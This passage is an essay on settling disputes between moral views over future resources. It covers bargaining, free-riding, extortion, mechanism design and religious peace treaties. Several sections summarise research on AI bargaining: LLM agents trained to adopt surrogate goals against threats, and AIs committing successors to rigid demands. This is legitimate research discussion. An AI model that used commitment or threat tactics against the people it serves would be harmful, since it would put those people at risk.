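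The argument works for any larger number *n*. A group of *n* − 1 players can limit its burden to 1 bag, and there are *n* such groups, so the groups' burdens can total at most *n*. But each player belongs to *n* − 1 groups, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1), which is greater than *n* whenever there are three or more players. With two players the two totals are equal, and each player can keep one bag.

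The conclusion depends partly on compensation. Abe (2020), in *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, studies a version without it, in which a group of players leaves only if every member is sure to gain. If three players have one bag each, keeping their own bags is stable, because if two of them dumped their bags on the third, the third could throw a bag at either one and leave that person no better off. It stops being stable when the burdens are very unequal. If the players have 3, 12 and 15 bags, the two with the most bags will gang up on the other, who can throw back at most 3.

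Abe proves that it is always stable for everyone to dump on the player who has the least garbage to start with. In this example, that player could end up with 27 bags while another has 3 and the third has none. A settlement can therefore last because its victim is too weak to retaliate, so its stability is not a reason to favor it.

A moral objection differs somewhat from a bag of garbage, since K minds T's practice wherever T puts it. The garbage game fits best when several views each have a practice that the others condemn, and any two can agree to respect each other's objections while ignoring the third's. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described the same problem in ordinary pollution, using two polluting firms, A and B, and a laundry, C. On their own, they earn $3,000, $8,000 and $24,000. Together, A and B could earn $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. All three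 together earn the most if the polluters close and the laundry shares the $40,000 it then earns. But for no pair to be able to earn more by itself, the three would need at least $41,000, half the sum of the pairs' earnings, which is more than the $40,000 available.

Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion that the firms would go on making and breaking deals forever. If they did, and split each gain equally, they would average about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. A three-way deal could give each firm more than that, so all three would want to make it last. They could include penalties in the contract, such as $10,000 for a polluter that reopened and $20,000 for the laundry if it made a separate deal with one polluter.

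Penalties would help keep a signed agreement in place if somebody could enforce them across a cosmic territory, a problem discussed in a later section. They do less to get the parties to sign. Before an agreement is signed, any two of the three parties can threaten to go ahead without the third, and each may hold out for better terms.

The starting rule can remove the instability. If the laundry could order the polluters to close, it would earn its $40,000 without anyone's agreement. In *The social cost problem, rights, and the (non)empty core*, Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal (2019) study one polluter facing many victims. They prove that a safe agreement is guaranteed only if the rights belong either to the polluter or to all the victims together. They also prove that no assignment of rights can both allow a safe agreement that fully compensates the victims and prevent any single victim from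 vetoing what everyone else has agreed. If T's neighbours hold a right against its practice, then either a single neighbour may be able to block the settlement or some who object to the practice may go uncompensated.

### Why a million owners might not cooperate

Even a deal that everyone wants can fail if each party hopes to benefit without contributing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. The million galaxy owners from the earlier example would all gain if everyone built happy civilisations instead of running simulations. But each would do better still by running simulations while the other 999,999 built the civilisations, and if all of them reason this way, nobody builds any.

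In a second example, there is $100 trillion to spend on basic goods, self-simulations and a shared good. People soon have enough basic goods, and they value a dollar spent on self-simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
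| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everybody acts together, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of the shared good, which that person values twice as much as a dollar of self-simulations. Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, but only if people can coordinate, because more contributors then mean larger gains. But coordination changes nothing if people give a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared causes whatever the return, as many donors seem to do now.

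Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve the problem, but now doubts it. People could sign an *assurance contract*, under which they pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires only 90%, people have a reason not to sign and to let others do so instead.

Suppose 1,000 people can each sign a contract to give a dollar to a shared good, binding only if at least 900 sign. Each person values a dollar of the shared good at one cent, so $900 of it is worth $9 to each of them. Anyone who doesn't sign gets that benefit free if 900 others do, so signing is worthwhile only if your signature might be the deciding one. In Forethought's model, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value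 a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory would get a benefit worth $900 for a dollar.

Paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails doesn't help much, because people refuse to sign in the hope that it will succeed without them. Advanced technology might even make things worse, because someone who expected to be asked for money could alter their own values to stop caring about the shared good. They would then avoid paying, while others funded what they had originally cared about. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it. Forethought adds that it has spent less time on contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed.

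It therefore favours keeping at least one government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods they vote for. Minorities then have to pay for things they don't value, and some of the collective decision-making that dividing the future was supposed to avoid comes back. A settlement between a few large parties may not need such a government. T, S and K can insist on unanimous consent because each can see whether the other two have signed, but a million separate owners can't rely on unanimous consent.

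### Ending practices that many people condemn

Forethought lists an end to factory farming as a moral public good, so the same analysis should apply to things people want to be rid of. Suppose a million owners each keep a practice that is worth 1 to them, and each instance of the practice causes every owner a loss of 0.001. Each owner gains 1 from their own practice and loses 1,000 from everyone's, a net loss of 999. If everyone stopped, each would be at 0, which is better for all of them. But an owner who stops alone gives up 1 and avoids a loss of only 0.001.

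Almost complete agreement would solve most of this problem. If only 1,000 owners carried on, everyone else would score −1. But people who think a single instance ruins everything would gain nothing from a contract that tolerates a few refusals. A tax of more than 1 on each instance would persuade all these owners to stop. Coase showed that such a tax would be unnecessary if people could bargain freely, but a million people can't do that when each is waiting for someone else to pay.

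Free-riding works differently when one party engages in the practice and many others condemn it. Suppose ten smaller groups held K's view and divided its territory, so that each had 1.5 points to spare. T wants at least 9.4 points to end the practice, so at least seven groups would have to contribute. Each might prefer to leave this to the others, but the temptation is weak because spare territory is worth nothing to them. It would be much stronger for linear views, which value every galaxy they give away. Bounded views may therefore be the most willing to give up territory in exchange for conduct terms.

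Forethought warns that coalitions might use their resources for things that others dislike, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or think worthless, such as turning large parts of space into nature preserves. It doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But a coalition's opponents could lose a great deal even if they have a larger coalition of their own.

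Suppose 400,000 of the million galaxy owners want to see wrongdoers punished, and the other 600,000 want happy civilisations. Each owner values a galaxy devoted to their group's project at 0.001 and a galaxy of simulations of themselves at 1. If everyone devotes their galaxy to their group's project, the punishers gain 400 each and the others gain 600 each. But if the others count each galaxy of punishment as a loss of 0.01, they also lose 4,000 each and end up at −3,400. They would have been better off if nobody had cooperated and everyone had simulated themselves. A tax that funded whatever a majority voted for wouldn't protect them from a coalition of punishers spending its own money. They would need the minimum standards to include a limit on punishment, agreed before the punishers organised.

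## Guarding against threats and exaggerated objections

People who hold one moral view might do something they have no interest in, just because people who hold another will give them resources to stop. People who punish wrongdoers, by contrast, want the punishment. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if he had never had to deal with her.

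A self-contained view is safe from this kind of extortion, because nothing Alice does in her own share matters to it, but S is very vulnerable. Suppose, as before, that a unit of T's resources normally contains 100 of happiness and 5 of suffering, and that T's followers could make the same unit produce 100 of suffering and no happiness. If they did this with one of T's 60 points, S's score would fall from −0.60 to −0.79. Giving T almost 19 of S's own 20 points would lower S's score less. Carrying out the threat would lower T's score by only about 0.02, even though T's followers dislike suffering too.

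### What carried-out threats would destroy

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calculates how much damage carrying out threats could do. Suppose people devote 1% of all resources to carrying out threats, in the worst way possible, and use the other 99% as well as possible. On a view that weighs good and bad equally, the future has 99 − 1 = 98% of the maximum value. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1%, so the future is worse than nothing.

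| Weight of bad relative to good | Value of the future if threats take 1% | Fraction spent on threats that cancels all value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −1% | 0.99% |

These figures are too optimistic for a view that controls only part of the future. If a view has a 20% share, assigns no value to the other shares, and gives bad things ten times as much weight as good things, threats that use 1% of all resources halve its score, from 0.20 to 0.10.

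Bounded views can do badly too. If 1% of 20 billion galaxies are filled with bad things, that is 200 million galaxies. On a view that applies the formula *n*/(*n* + 1) separately to good and bad, the future is then worth almost exactly 0, because both are close to their limits. Forethought expects the future to be worth nothing at best on such a view if threats use even a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

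Threats that nobody carries out also do damage, because the victims give up resources to avoid the harm. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources without any threat being carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject in depth. There is little public writing on it, partly because researchers worry that learning about threats makes people more likely to use them.

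### Telling a threat from an offer

K's earlier deal with T looks a little like extortion, since K hands over 15 points to stop something it hates. One way to tell an ordinary offer from a threat is to ask what T would have done if no deal had been possible. T's followers like having servants and would keep them even if K had nothing to give, so T is making an ordinary offer. T would be making a threat if it said it would create twice as many servants as it wants unless K pays, because it would not create the extra ones without the prospect of payment.

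This test identifies the cases where willingness to pay causes the problem. But only T knows what it would have done, and T gains by misrepresenting this. T could create the extra servants years before the talks and call them a tradition. It could also keep some suffering that it would otherwise have removed for its own reasons, in order to sell the removal to S.

Past behaviour is a poor test of whether a demand is a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a philosophy course handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Likewise, if T asked K for 10 points last year and asks for 15 this year, T need not be threatening anyone.

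The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains that philosophers have found it hard to distinguish threats from offers because both have the same logical form, in which one party will bring about a result if and only if the other does something. A threat differs from an offer in that it would leave its target worse off than some baseline. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

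Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. The no-deal test classes it as an offer, since without a deal the owner would have kept beating the slave. K might say that its deal with T is no different, because T is asking for something in return for stopping what it should never have done.

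When the two baselines conflict, Nozick suggested using the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to matter in every case, with odd results. In an example from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee. Gorr accepts that this is coercive. By that standard, nearly every term in which an objector compensates another view for changing its conduct is the product of coercion. Alan Wertheimer's more plausible test usually depends on whether the proposer is threatening to violate the recipient's rights. But a settlement has to decide what rights each view has over the others' conduct, so the parties can't use those rights to decide which proposals to allow while they negotiate.

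### Bans and refusals

The parties could ban conduct that nobody values for itself, such as creating miserable beings purely to horrify S. Everyone except an extorter could accept this. But an extorter could switch to conduct that somebody does value. T could threaten to keep more servants than it wants, and no inspector could tell which were surplus. A party that wants wrongdoers to suffer could threaten harsher punishments.

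Existing law forbids threats of violence and many kinds of blackmail, and people can often escape contracts they signed under duress. Forethought notes that these rules still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. It also doubts that the parties would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

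Instead of banning threats, the parties could refuse to give in to them. If T knows that S will never give in, T has nothing to gain by making a threat. But T might still carry out a threat after a refusal, even though it would lose 0.02 by doing so. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, gives several reasons why threateners might not back down. They may want a reputation for carrying out their threats, or they may have committed themselves in advance. People also often reject an unfair split of a sum of money even when rejecting it leaves both sides with nothing.

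Suppose T demands 10 points. Conceding them would leave S at −0.70. Refusing would leave S at −0.60 if T is bluffing and −0.79 if T carries out the threat. In a single encounter, then, S should refuse only if it thinks the chance that T will act is below about 53%. A reputation for refusing would deter later threats, but S can't build one without risking the −0.79 outcome.

The worst outcome occurs when both sides commit to incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in 60% before either learns what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But the other could then exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to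 stay inflexible.

A blanket refusal can also block good deals. If S won't give T anything in return for any change in T's conduct, because T might have staged the problem, S loses the reform that would have raised its score from −0.60 to −0.075.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Another defence aims to make threats harmless rather than prevent them. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal*, which is something it deliberately starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

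In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, makes herself care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, and she can lose as much money as before. But if she refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

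S could adopt a hatred of galaxies full of inert platinum. If T carried out a threat to fill one point of its territory that way, S's score by its original standards would rise from −0.60 to −0.59, because the platinum would replace a civilisation that contained some suffering. Baumann discusses surrogate goals of this kind, where carrying out the threat produces something good, but thinks they are especially likely to go wrong.

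Even the ordinary version is hard to get right. S must respond to threats of platinum exactly as it would to threats of suffering, and T must believe that it will. T must also find the platinum threat at least as attractive as the suffering threat. If S's new goal makes extortion less profitable, T may punish S for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at what S originally cared about. If the goal makes extortion much easier, S will face more of it.

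Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds two problems. First, S may not know how many resources each threat would take from T, so to be safe it has to make the platinum threat clearly take fewer, which weakens its bargaining position. Second, people usually judge what others value from what they do. S constantly campaigns against suffering but ideally puts no resources into preventing platinum, so T has little reason to think S cares about platinum. Baumann hopes that designers could solve the second problem by making an AI's goals visible to everyone.

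*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the first experiments. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens to harm a language model's user, for example by spending $100 on hostile advertising. In a matching version of each, the person threatens to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often to both threats.

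Simply instructing the model to treat money-burning threats like ordinary threats worked poorly. Additional training and a three-step procedure both worked much better. In the three-step procedure, one prompt detected a money-burning threat, a second translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, asked for a decision. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn for unrelated reasons, it changed the model's behaviour by roughly 1–5%.

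The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, so the results probably understate how well current systems could do this. But the study tested only the target's side, and the model could only give in or refuse. It doesn't show that an extorter would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a third party complicates matters, because a real threat might affect it while the harmless substitute wouldn't. In the running example, K would care whether T used servants to carry out a threat against S, but not whether T stockpiled platinum.

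### Fixing the baseline before bargaining

Before negotiating over changes, the parties could also write down what each may do in its own share. T could then ask for something in return for doing better than this baseline, but not for refraining from doing worse. This would remove the argument about what T would have done anyway, but it would also give T a reason to behave as badly as possible until the baseline is recorded. A baseline set by what people ought to do avoids this problem but requires a moral agreement that the parties lack. Also, no list written now could cover every practice that people might invent over billions of years.

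Timing also matters for surrogate goals, which Center on Long-Term Risk suggests may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If S already hates platinum when it decides what to demand, it has something to lose from a breakdown and no reason to inflate its demands. If it sets its demands first, expecting to adopt the harmless substitute later, it has much less to lose and might demand more. Economists call this *moral hazard*, as when insured drivers take less care. The same problem affects *safe Pareto improvements*, the broader class of changes to bargaining that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two rivals might agree to fight without doomsday devices if their demands conflict. Each would want assurance that the agreement won't encourage the other to demand more, and the agenda leaves open what form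 it should take.

### Why stated losses grow

When objectors have to give something up in exchange for conduct terms, owners have a reason to make threats. The settlement could instead require owners to compensate objectors, but then objectors have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

Suppose an owner may continue a practice only if it compensates the objector for the objector's stated loss. The objector's real loss is 4 units of territory. The practice is worth somewhere between 0 and 20 units to the owner, and the objector considers every value in that range equally likely.

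| Stated loss | Chance that the owner pays and continues | Objector's profit if so | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 60% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 40% | 8 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 20% | 12 | 2.4 |

The objector does best by claiming three times the real loss. The owner then gives up the practice whenever it is worth between 4 and 12 units, which happens 40% of the time, even though the owner could have covered the real loss and still gained.

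If no money changes hands and the settlement bans a practice whenever the stated loss exceeds the stated benefit, the objector can claim a loss above 12. Both sides will claim as much as anyone will believe. If the objector must pay for the ban, the objector will understate the loss to get a lower price, while the owner will exaggerate how much the practice matters. So nobody can correct for the bias without first knowing who pays.

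### What mechanism design can do

*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do well by telling the truth. Its best-known negative result is in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). A seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but has only a probability distribution for the other's value, and the ranges of possible values overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that if both can refuse to take part and nobody outside adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

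For a conduct term, T can be the seller of its right to keep servants, and K the buyer. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side names a price, and if K's is at least as high as T's, they settle halfway between. In equilibrium, T asks for two-thirds of its true value plus 1/4, and K offers two-thirds of its true value plus 1/12. If the practice is worth 0.5 to T and ending it is worth 0.7 to K, T asks for 0.583 and K offers 0.55. There is no deal, although both would have gained at any price between 0.5 and 0.7.

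These strategies produce a deal only if K's value exceeds T's by at least 1/4. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable. In this example, no other voluntary procedure can secure larger expected gains without outside money.

A subsidy would solve the problem. K could pay T's stated value and T could receive K's. Neither side's statement would then affect its own price, so both would do best to be honest. In the example, K pays 0.5 and T receives 0.7, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.2. The average subsidy needed is 1/6, which equals the total gain the parties can expect from their deals. If the settlement has already divided everything among them, there is no outsider to pay it.

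Giving up the right to refuse would also help. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier procedures that are efficient without a subsidy but leave some people expecting to do worse than they would without trade. People might accept such a procedure if they signed before they knew how strongly they would object to things, perhaps before a long period of reflection. Once they knew, someone with an unfavourable value would want to leave.

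The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds, a fixed price of 2 always gives the efficient outcome. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to people however much they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences don't depend too heavily on their private information. This may be encouraging for bounded views, since extra territory is worth less to them the more they have.

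Bargaining over two things at once can also help, depending on who owns them. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, find that efficiency is possible if each party starts with one asset and the two are worth more together than separately, but impossible if one party starts with both. This matters to people who think a single instance of a practice ruins everything, because control over conduct in one region is worthless to them without control over the other. If T owns both regions and values them more as a pair, it will sometimes refuse a deal that would benefit both sides.

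Figueroa and Skreta also mention earlier work on linking many independent decisions. If a party has to report on a thousand issues and may call only a hundred severe, it has a reason to pick the hundred it minds most. The outcome is close to efficient when there are many similar issues. The method helps little with K, which has one overriding complaint.

People in experiments behave roughly as the theorem suggests. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) compared two-person bargaining in which both sides knew everything with bargaining in which each had private information. Private information made outcomes significantly less efficient, and talks often broke down.

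### Objections that people cultivate

All these procedures are meant to get people to report their values honestly, so they don't protect against a party that changes its values. If owners must compensate objectors, K's leaders could teach the next generation to find T's practice twice as painful. The new objections would be sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag them. Technology that lets people edit their own values would make this quicker.

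The settlement could count only objections that predate the talks. This rule would exclude the objections of people who later came to condemn a practice after honest reflection. Parties who expected the talks could also start cultivating objections early.

Such a rule would also interfere with surrogate goals, which are deliberately adopted objections. If S learned to hate platinum and the settlement compensated every objection, S could demand compensation from anyone who stockpiled it. If the settlement ignored recent objections, S would get no compensation, but it could still hand over galaxies to stop a platinum threat, which is all the defence requires. Baumann also suggests a *dormant* surrogate goal, under which S would mind platinum only when someone made it to carry out a threat. S would then have no claim over ordinary platinum, but it would again need a reliable way to tell a threat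 from a trade.

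## Learning from religious settlements between condemning parties

The settlements between Catholics and Protestants in early modern Europe are the best-documented case of a division between parties who condemned each other. After the Reformation split western Christianity in the 1520s, each side believed that the other's worship insulted God and led souls to damnation, so neither needed to exaggerate its objections. Many rulers also feared that God would punish a whole country for the heresy it allowed. The two sides still divided territory and agreed on some rules for what happened inside it.

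| Settlement | Basic idea | Held for | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg, 1555 | Each ruler picks one of two faiths for his own lands | 63 years | Disputes over church lands and over Calvinists, then war |
| Warsaw, 1573 | Nobles of different faiths promise one another peace | 85 years before parliament restricted it | The minority shrank and the majority rewrote the law |
| Nantes, 1598 | A Catholic king grants his Protestant minority limited rights | 87 years | A later king revoked it |
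| Westphalia, 1648 | Religious rights stay as they were in 1624 | 155 years | The reorganisation of the Empire in 1803 |

The durations overstate how well the settlements held, since each was under strain long before it failed. Four cases are also too few to isolate a cause, but we know in detail which clauses people fought over.

### Augsburg and the problem of converts

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose federation of principalities, bishoprics and cities, most of them German, under an elected emperor. After two wars over religion, its assembly agreed on something close to a plain division. With some exceptions, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, available in translation from German History in Documents and Images, let rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism and require their subjects to conform or leave. Lawyers later called this *cuius regio, eius religio*,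 "whose realm, his religion".

The settlement also barred rulers from attacking one another over religion, enticing another ruler's subjects to change faith, or protecting those who did. People who wanted to leave could sell their property and go once they had paid their back taxes and, if they were serfs, the price of their freedom. Cities that already had both faiths had to let both continue.

Neither side had to admit that the other was right, because the peace was officially provisional. It would last until Christians reunited, and would stay in force if they never did. A settlement among moral views could be provisional in the same way, since people who expect their opponents to change their minds eventually may sign a truce even if they would refuse a permanent concession.

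Two gaps in the treaty caused most of the damage. The first concerned bishops who ruled territories. A secular prince who became a Lutheran could make his lands Lutheran too, but Catholics would not let a bishop do the same. The negotiators couldn't agree, and the treaty records their disagreement. King Ferdinand, acting for his brother the emperor, then decreed that a bishop who converted must give up his office and its income to a Catholic successor.

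In the 1580s the archbishop of Cologne turned Protestant and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Catholic forces drove him out in a five-year war.

A division of the future would face the same question. Suppose the people in K's 20% gradually adopted T's view and the territory went with them. T's practice could then cover 80% of all resources, and the score by K's original standards would fall from 0.70 to −0.40, even though nobody had broken the agreement. If the territory had to stay with K's view, the converts would have to move out or live under rules they no longer believed in. Augsburg used the first rule for princes and the second for bishops, and people fought over the boundary between the two.

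The second gap was a single sentence that excluded every other faith from the peace. Hardly any German rulers were Calvinists in 1555, but the ruler of the Palatinate, another elector, became one within a decade, and others followed. In 1619 one of his successors accepted the crown of Bohemia from rebels against the Catholic Habsburgs, which helped turn a local revolt into the Thirty Years War. Even a settlement that includes every existing view needs a procedure for admitting new ones, because over billions of years most of the views that matter may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

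Leaving a clause unenforced was dangerous too. Protestants went on taking over church lands for decades after 1555, and weak emperors could do little to stop them. In 1629, after a run of victories, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered them to give back everything they had taken since 1552. The text of the 1555 settlement gave him a fair case, but two generations had arranged their lives assuming nobody would enforce the clause, and the order pushed even loyal Lutheran princes towards his enemies.

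### Warsaw and the shrinking minority

In Poland-Lithuania, nobles of different faiths sat in the same parliament, and no ruler could sort them into separate territories. When the king died without an heir in 1572, a leading candidate to replace him was Henry of Valois, a French prince accused of taking part in that summer's St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants (Polish History). The nobles who met in Warsaw the following January promised one another that they "will not for a different faith or a change of churches shed blood" (translated in Free Speech History's *1573*). They also ruled out confiscation, prison and banishment.

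Ptaszynski disputes the common view among historians that the Warsaw Confederation was exceptionally tolerant, arguing that they use the word loosely and underrate how much the massacre influenced the signatories. On that reading, the nobles mainly wanted safety. This makes them more relevant here, because parties dividing the future might have no better motive.

No court or army enforced the promise, and Kempa (2023), in *Konfederacja warszawska w trzech bezkrólewiach poprzedzających rządy kolejnych monarchów z dynastii Wazów*, notes that it dealt with violators only in general terms. Its main support was the coronation oath. Protestants would accept a Catholic king only if he swore to keep the religious peace, and the Catholic Church worked hard to stop him from swearing it. Gregorowicz (2023), in *Impietas Gravissima*, follows this campaign through the letters of papal diplomats. Cardinal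 Commendone, the pope's envoy, warned the nobles against mixing faiths by telling them that mingled seeds could not give a good harvest. All but two of the bishops protested against the Confederation.

At his coronation in 1574, Henry first took an oath without the promised clause. A Protestant magnate noticed and threatened that the nobility would not recognise him as king. Henry added the words about peace, and a bishop immediately added that the rights of the Church must remain unharmed. Two years later another papal envoy proposed an oath that kept the word "peace" and dropped the rest, so that a king could say he had promised only to avoid civil war and had never agreed to let heresy spread.

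Vague wording had helped the two sides to sign, but it also let each understand the agreement differently. If T promised K to "respect the dignity" of its servants, both could sign and discover a century later that they had meant different things.

The peace lasted as long as it did partly because Catholic nobles also benefited from it. *Local Diets and Religious Tolerance* (1993) describes religious peace as tied to the equal liberties of the whole gentry, so an attack on a Protestant noble also threatened Catholic nobles. A minority is safer when the rule that protects it also protects something the majority wants.

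But the number of Protestant nobles fell sharply in the early seventeenth century, as families returned to Catholicism. Wars with Lutheran Sweden and Orthodox Russia then made dissenters look like traitors. Kriegseisen (1996), in *Between Intolerance and Persecution*, sets out what followed:

- In 1658 parliament banished the anti-Trinitarians, a small and radical Protestant group.
- In 1668 it banned conversion from Catholicism. Courts later treated a Protestant funeral as an incitement to convert.
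- In 1717 it ordered the demolition of Protestant churches built after 1632, and forbade singing and sermons at services in private homes.
- In 1733 it barred Protestants from public office and from contact with neighbouring governments.

There were about 570 Protestant communities at the end of the sixteenth century, but only 60 churches and schools survived until parliament restored toleration in 1768. Kriegseisen points out that the number was already falling while nobody was persecuting Protestants, so we can't blame the whole decline on these laws. The order of events matters more, because a group can shrink through conversion and emigration without any injustice and then be too weak to defend terms it once negotiated as an equal.

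Foreign protectors both helped and harmed the religious minorities they defended. Ciesielski (2018), in *When other Rulers defend Dissidents*, describes how Charles XII of Sweden won privileges for Polish Protestants in 1705, which increased Catholic hostility towards them. They lost those privileges five years later. The ban on seeking foreign help came after decades of such interventions. Yet Kriegseisen also credits ambassadors and Saxon courtiers with keeping many of the harsher measures from taking effect. K might face a similar dilemma if a minority within T's share held K's views. By speaking up for that minority, K could make its members look like agents of a rival power.

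### Nantes and the revocable grant

The French settlement was the most lopsided. Henry IV, who had converted from Protestantism to Catholicism to secure the throne, issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 after more than three decades of civil wars. It kept Catholicism as the official religion and restored Catholic worship wherever it had lapsed. The Huguenots, the Protestant minority, could hold office and worship publicly in certain places, though not in Paris. Special courts with judges from both faiths heard their cases. Separate royal warrants let the Huguenots keep garrisons in dozens of fortified towns.

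The garrisons were meant to make the king's promise credible, but later governments saw them as a state within the state. After Huguenot rebellions in the 1620s, Cardinal Richelieu took the garrison towns but left the religious rights in place. From then on the Huguenots depended on the crown's goodwill. Louis XIV read the edict as narrowly as he could, closed churches and lodged soldiers in Protestant homes until the families converted. In October 1685 he revoked the edict on the pretext that too few Protestants remained for it to have a purpose.

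Louis XIV gave Protestant pastors two weeks to convert or leave. He banned ordinary Protestants from holding services and forbade them to emigrate, and men caught at the border could be sent to the galleys. Roughly 200,000 people escaped anyway. The government that broke the settlement also took away the right to leave, just when people most needed it. A right to leave T's territory would be similarly fragile if only T's own officials could honour it.

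### Westphalia and the frozen date

The treaties of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, after roughly 4.5 to 8 million deaths. Even then, the parties negotiated in two cities about 50 kilometres apart because, according to Milestone Documents' *Treaty of Westphalia*, the pope's representative refused to sit in a room with a "heretic" and Sweden refused papal mediation.

The treaty signed at Osnabrück, which German History in Documents and Images also translates, kept the Augsburg peace and fixed most of its known faults. It admitted Calvinists on equal terms. It settled the quarrel over church property by letting whoever had held a property on 1 January 1624 keep it, and it used the same year to decide where people could worship. Catholic and Lutheran communities that had shared a monastery or hospital would go on sharing it in the 1624 proportions.

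Because the date was 24 years in the past, nobody could improve their position by seizing property before the signing. This avoids the problem, described in the previous section, of a party behaving as badly as possible until someone records the baseline. The two sides still bargained hard over the year. Protestants wanted 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics wanted a date close to 1630, after their victories.

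Freezing arrangements as they stood on a past date, as the Peace of Westphalia did with 1624, would protect existing holy sites and the Earth's ecosystems, but galaxies that nobody has reached have no past arrangements to preserve. The parties could freeze practices instead of places, so that the holders of each share could continue whatever they already did at some past date but would need consent for anything new. That would suit K if T had no servants by then. It would also stop everyone from adopting harmless new practices without consent.

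Osnabrück also protected minorities inside a ruler's territory. People who had no right of worship in 1624 could still hold devotions at home, attend public services in neighbouring territories and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. Rulers could not exclude them from guilds, hospitals or churchyards. But rulers seem to have kept some power to expel them, since another clause sets out the property rights of subjects whose lord orders them to leave. The introduction to the translation therefore seems to go too far in concluding that rulers lost the right to make subjects choose between conformity and emigration. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered out more than 20,000 Protestants, most of whom resettled in Prussian territory.

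The last big change was to voting in the Empire's assembly, where Catholics had a majority and could outvote Protestants on any religious question. After 1648 the assembly could split into a Catholic and a Protestant body on such questions, and nothing passed unless both agreed. This veto was much safer than the one that would let S keep T's 60% empty, because neither body could take something away from the other by refusing to agree. If they deadlocked, everyone kept the rights the treaty had already given them. A similar rule for T, S and K would leave each party's existing rights in place and stop T from using its 60% to rewrite the settlement.

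The Peace of Westphalia was carefully drafted, but it tolerated only the three faiths it named, and the emperor largely kept his own Austrian lands outside its protections. The treaty lasted, but it also had two foreign guarantors with armies, France and Sweden, so nobody knows how much the drafting contributed.

### Hidden churches and Sunday journeys

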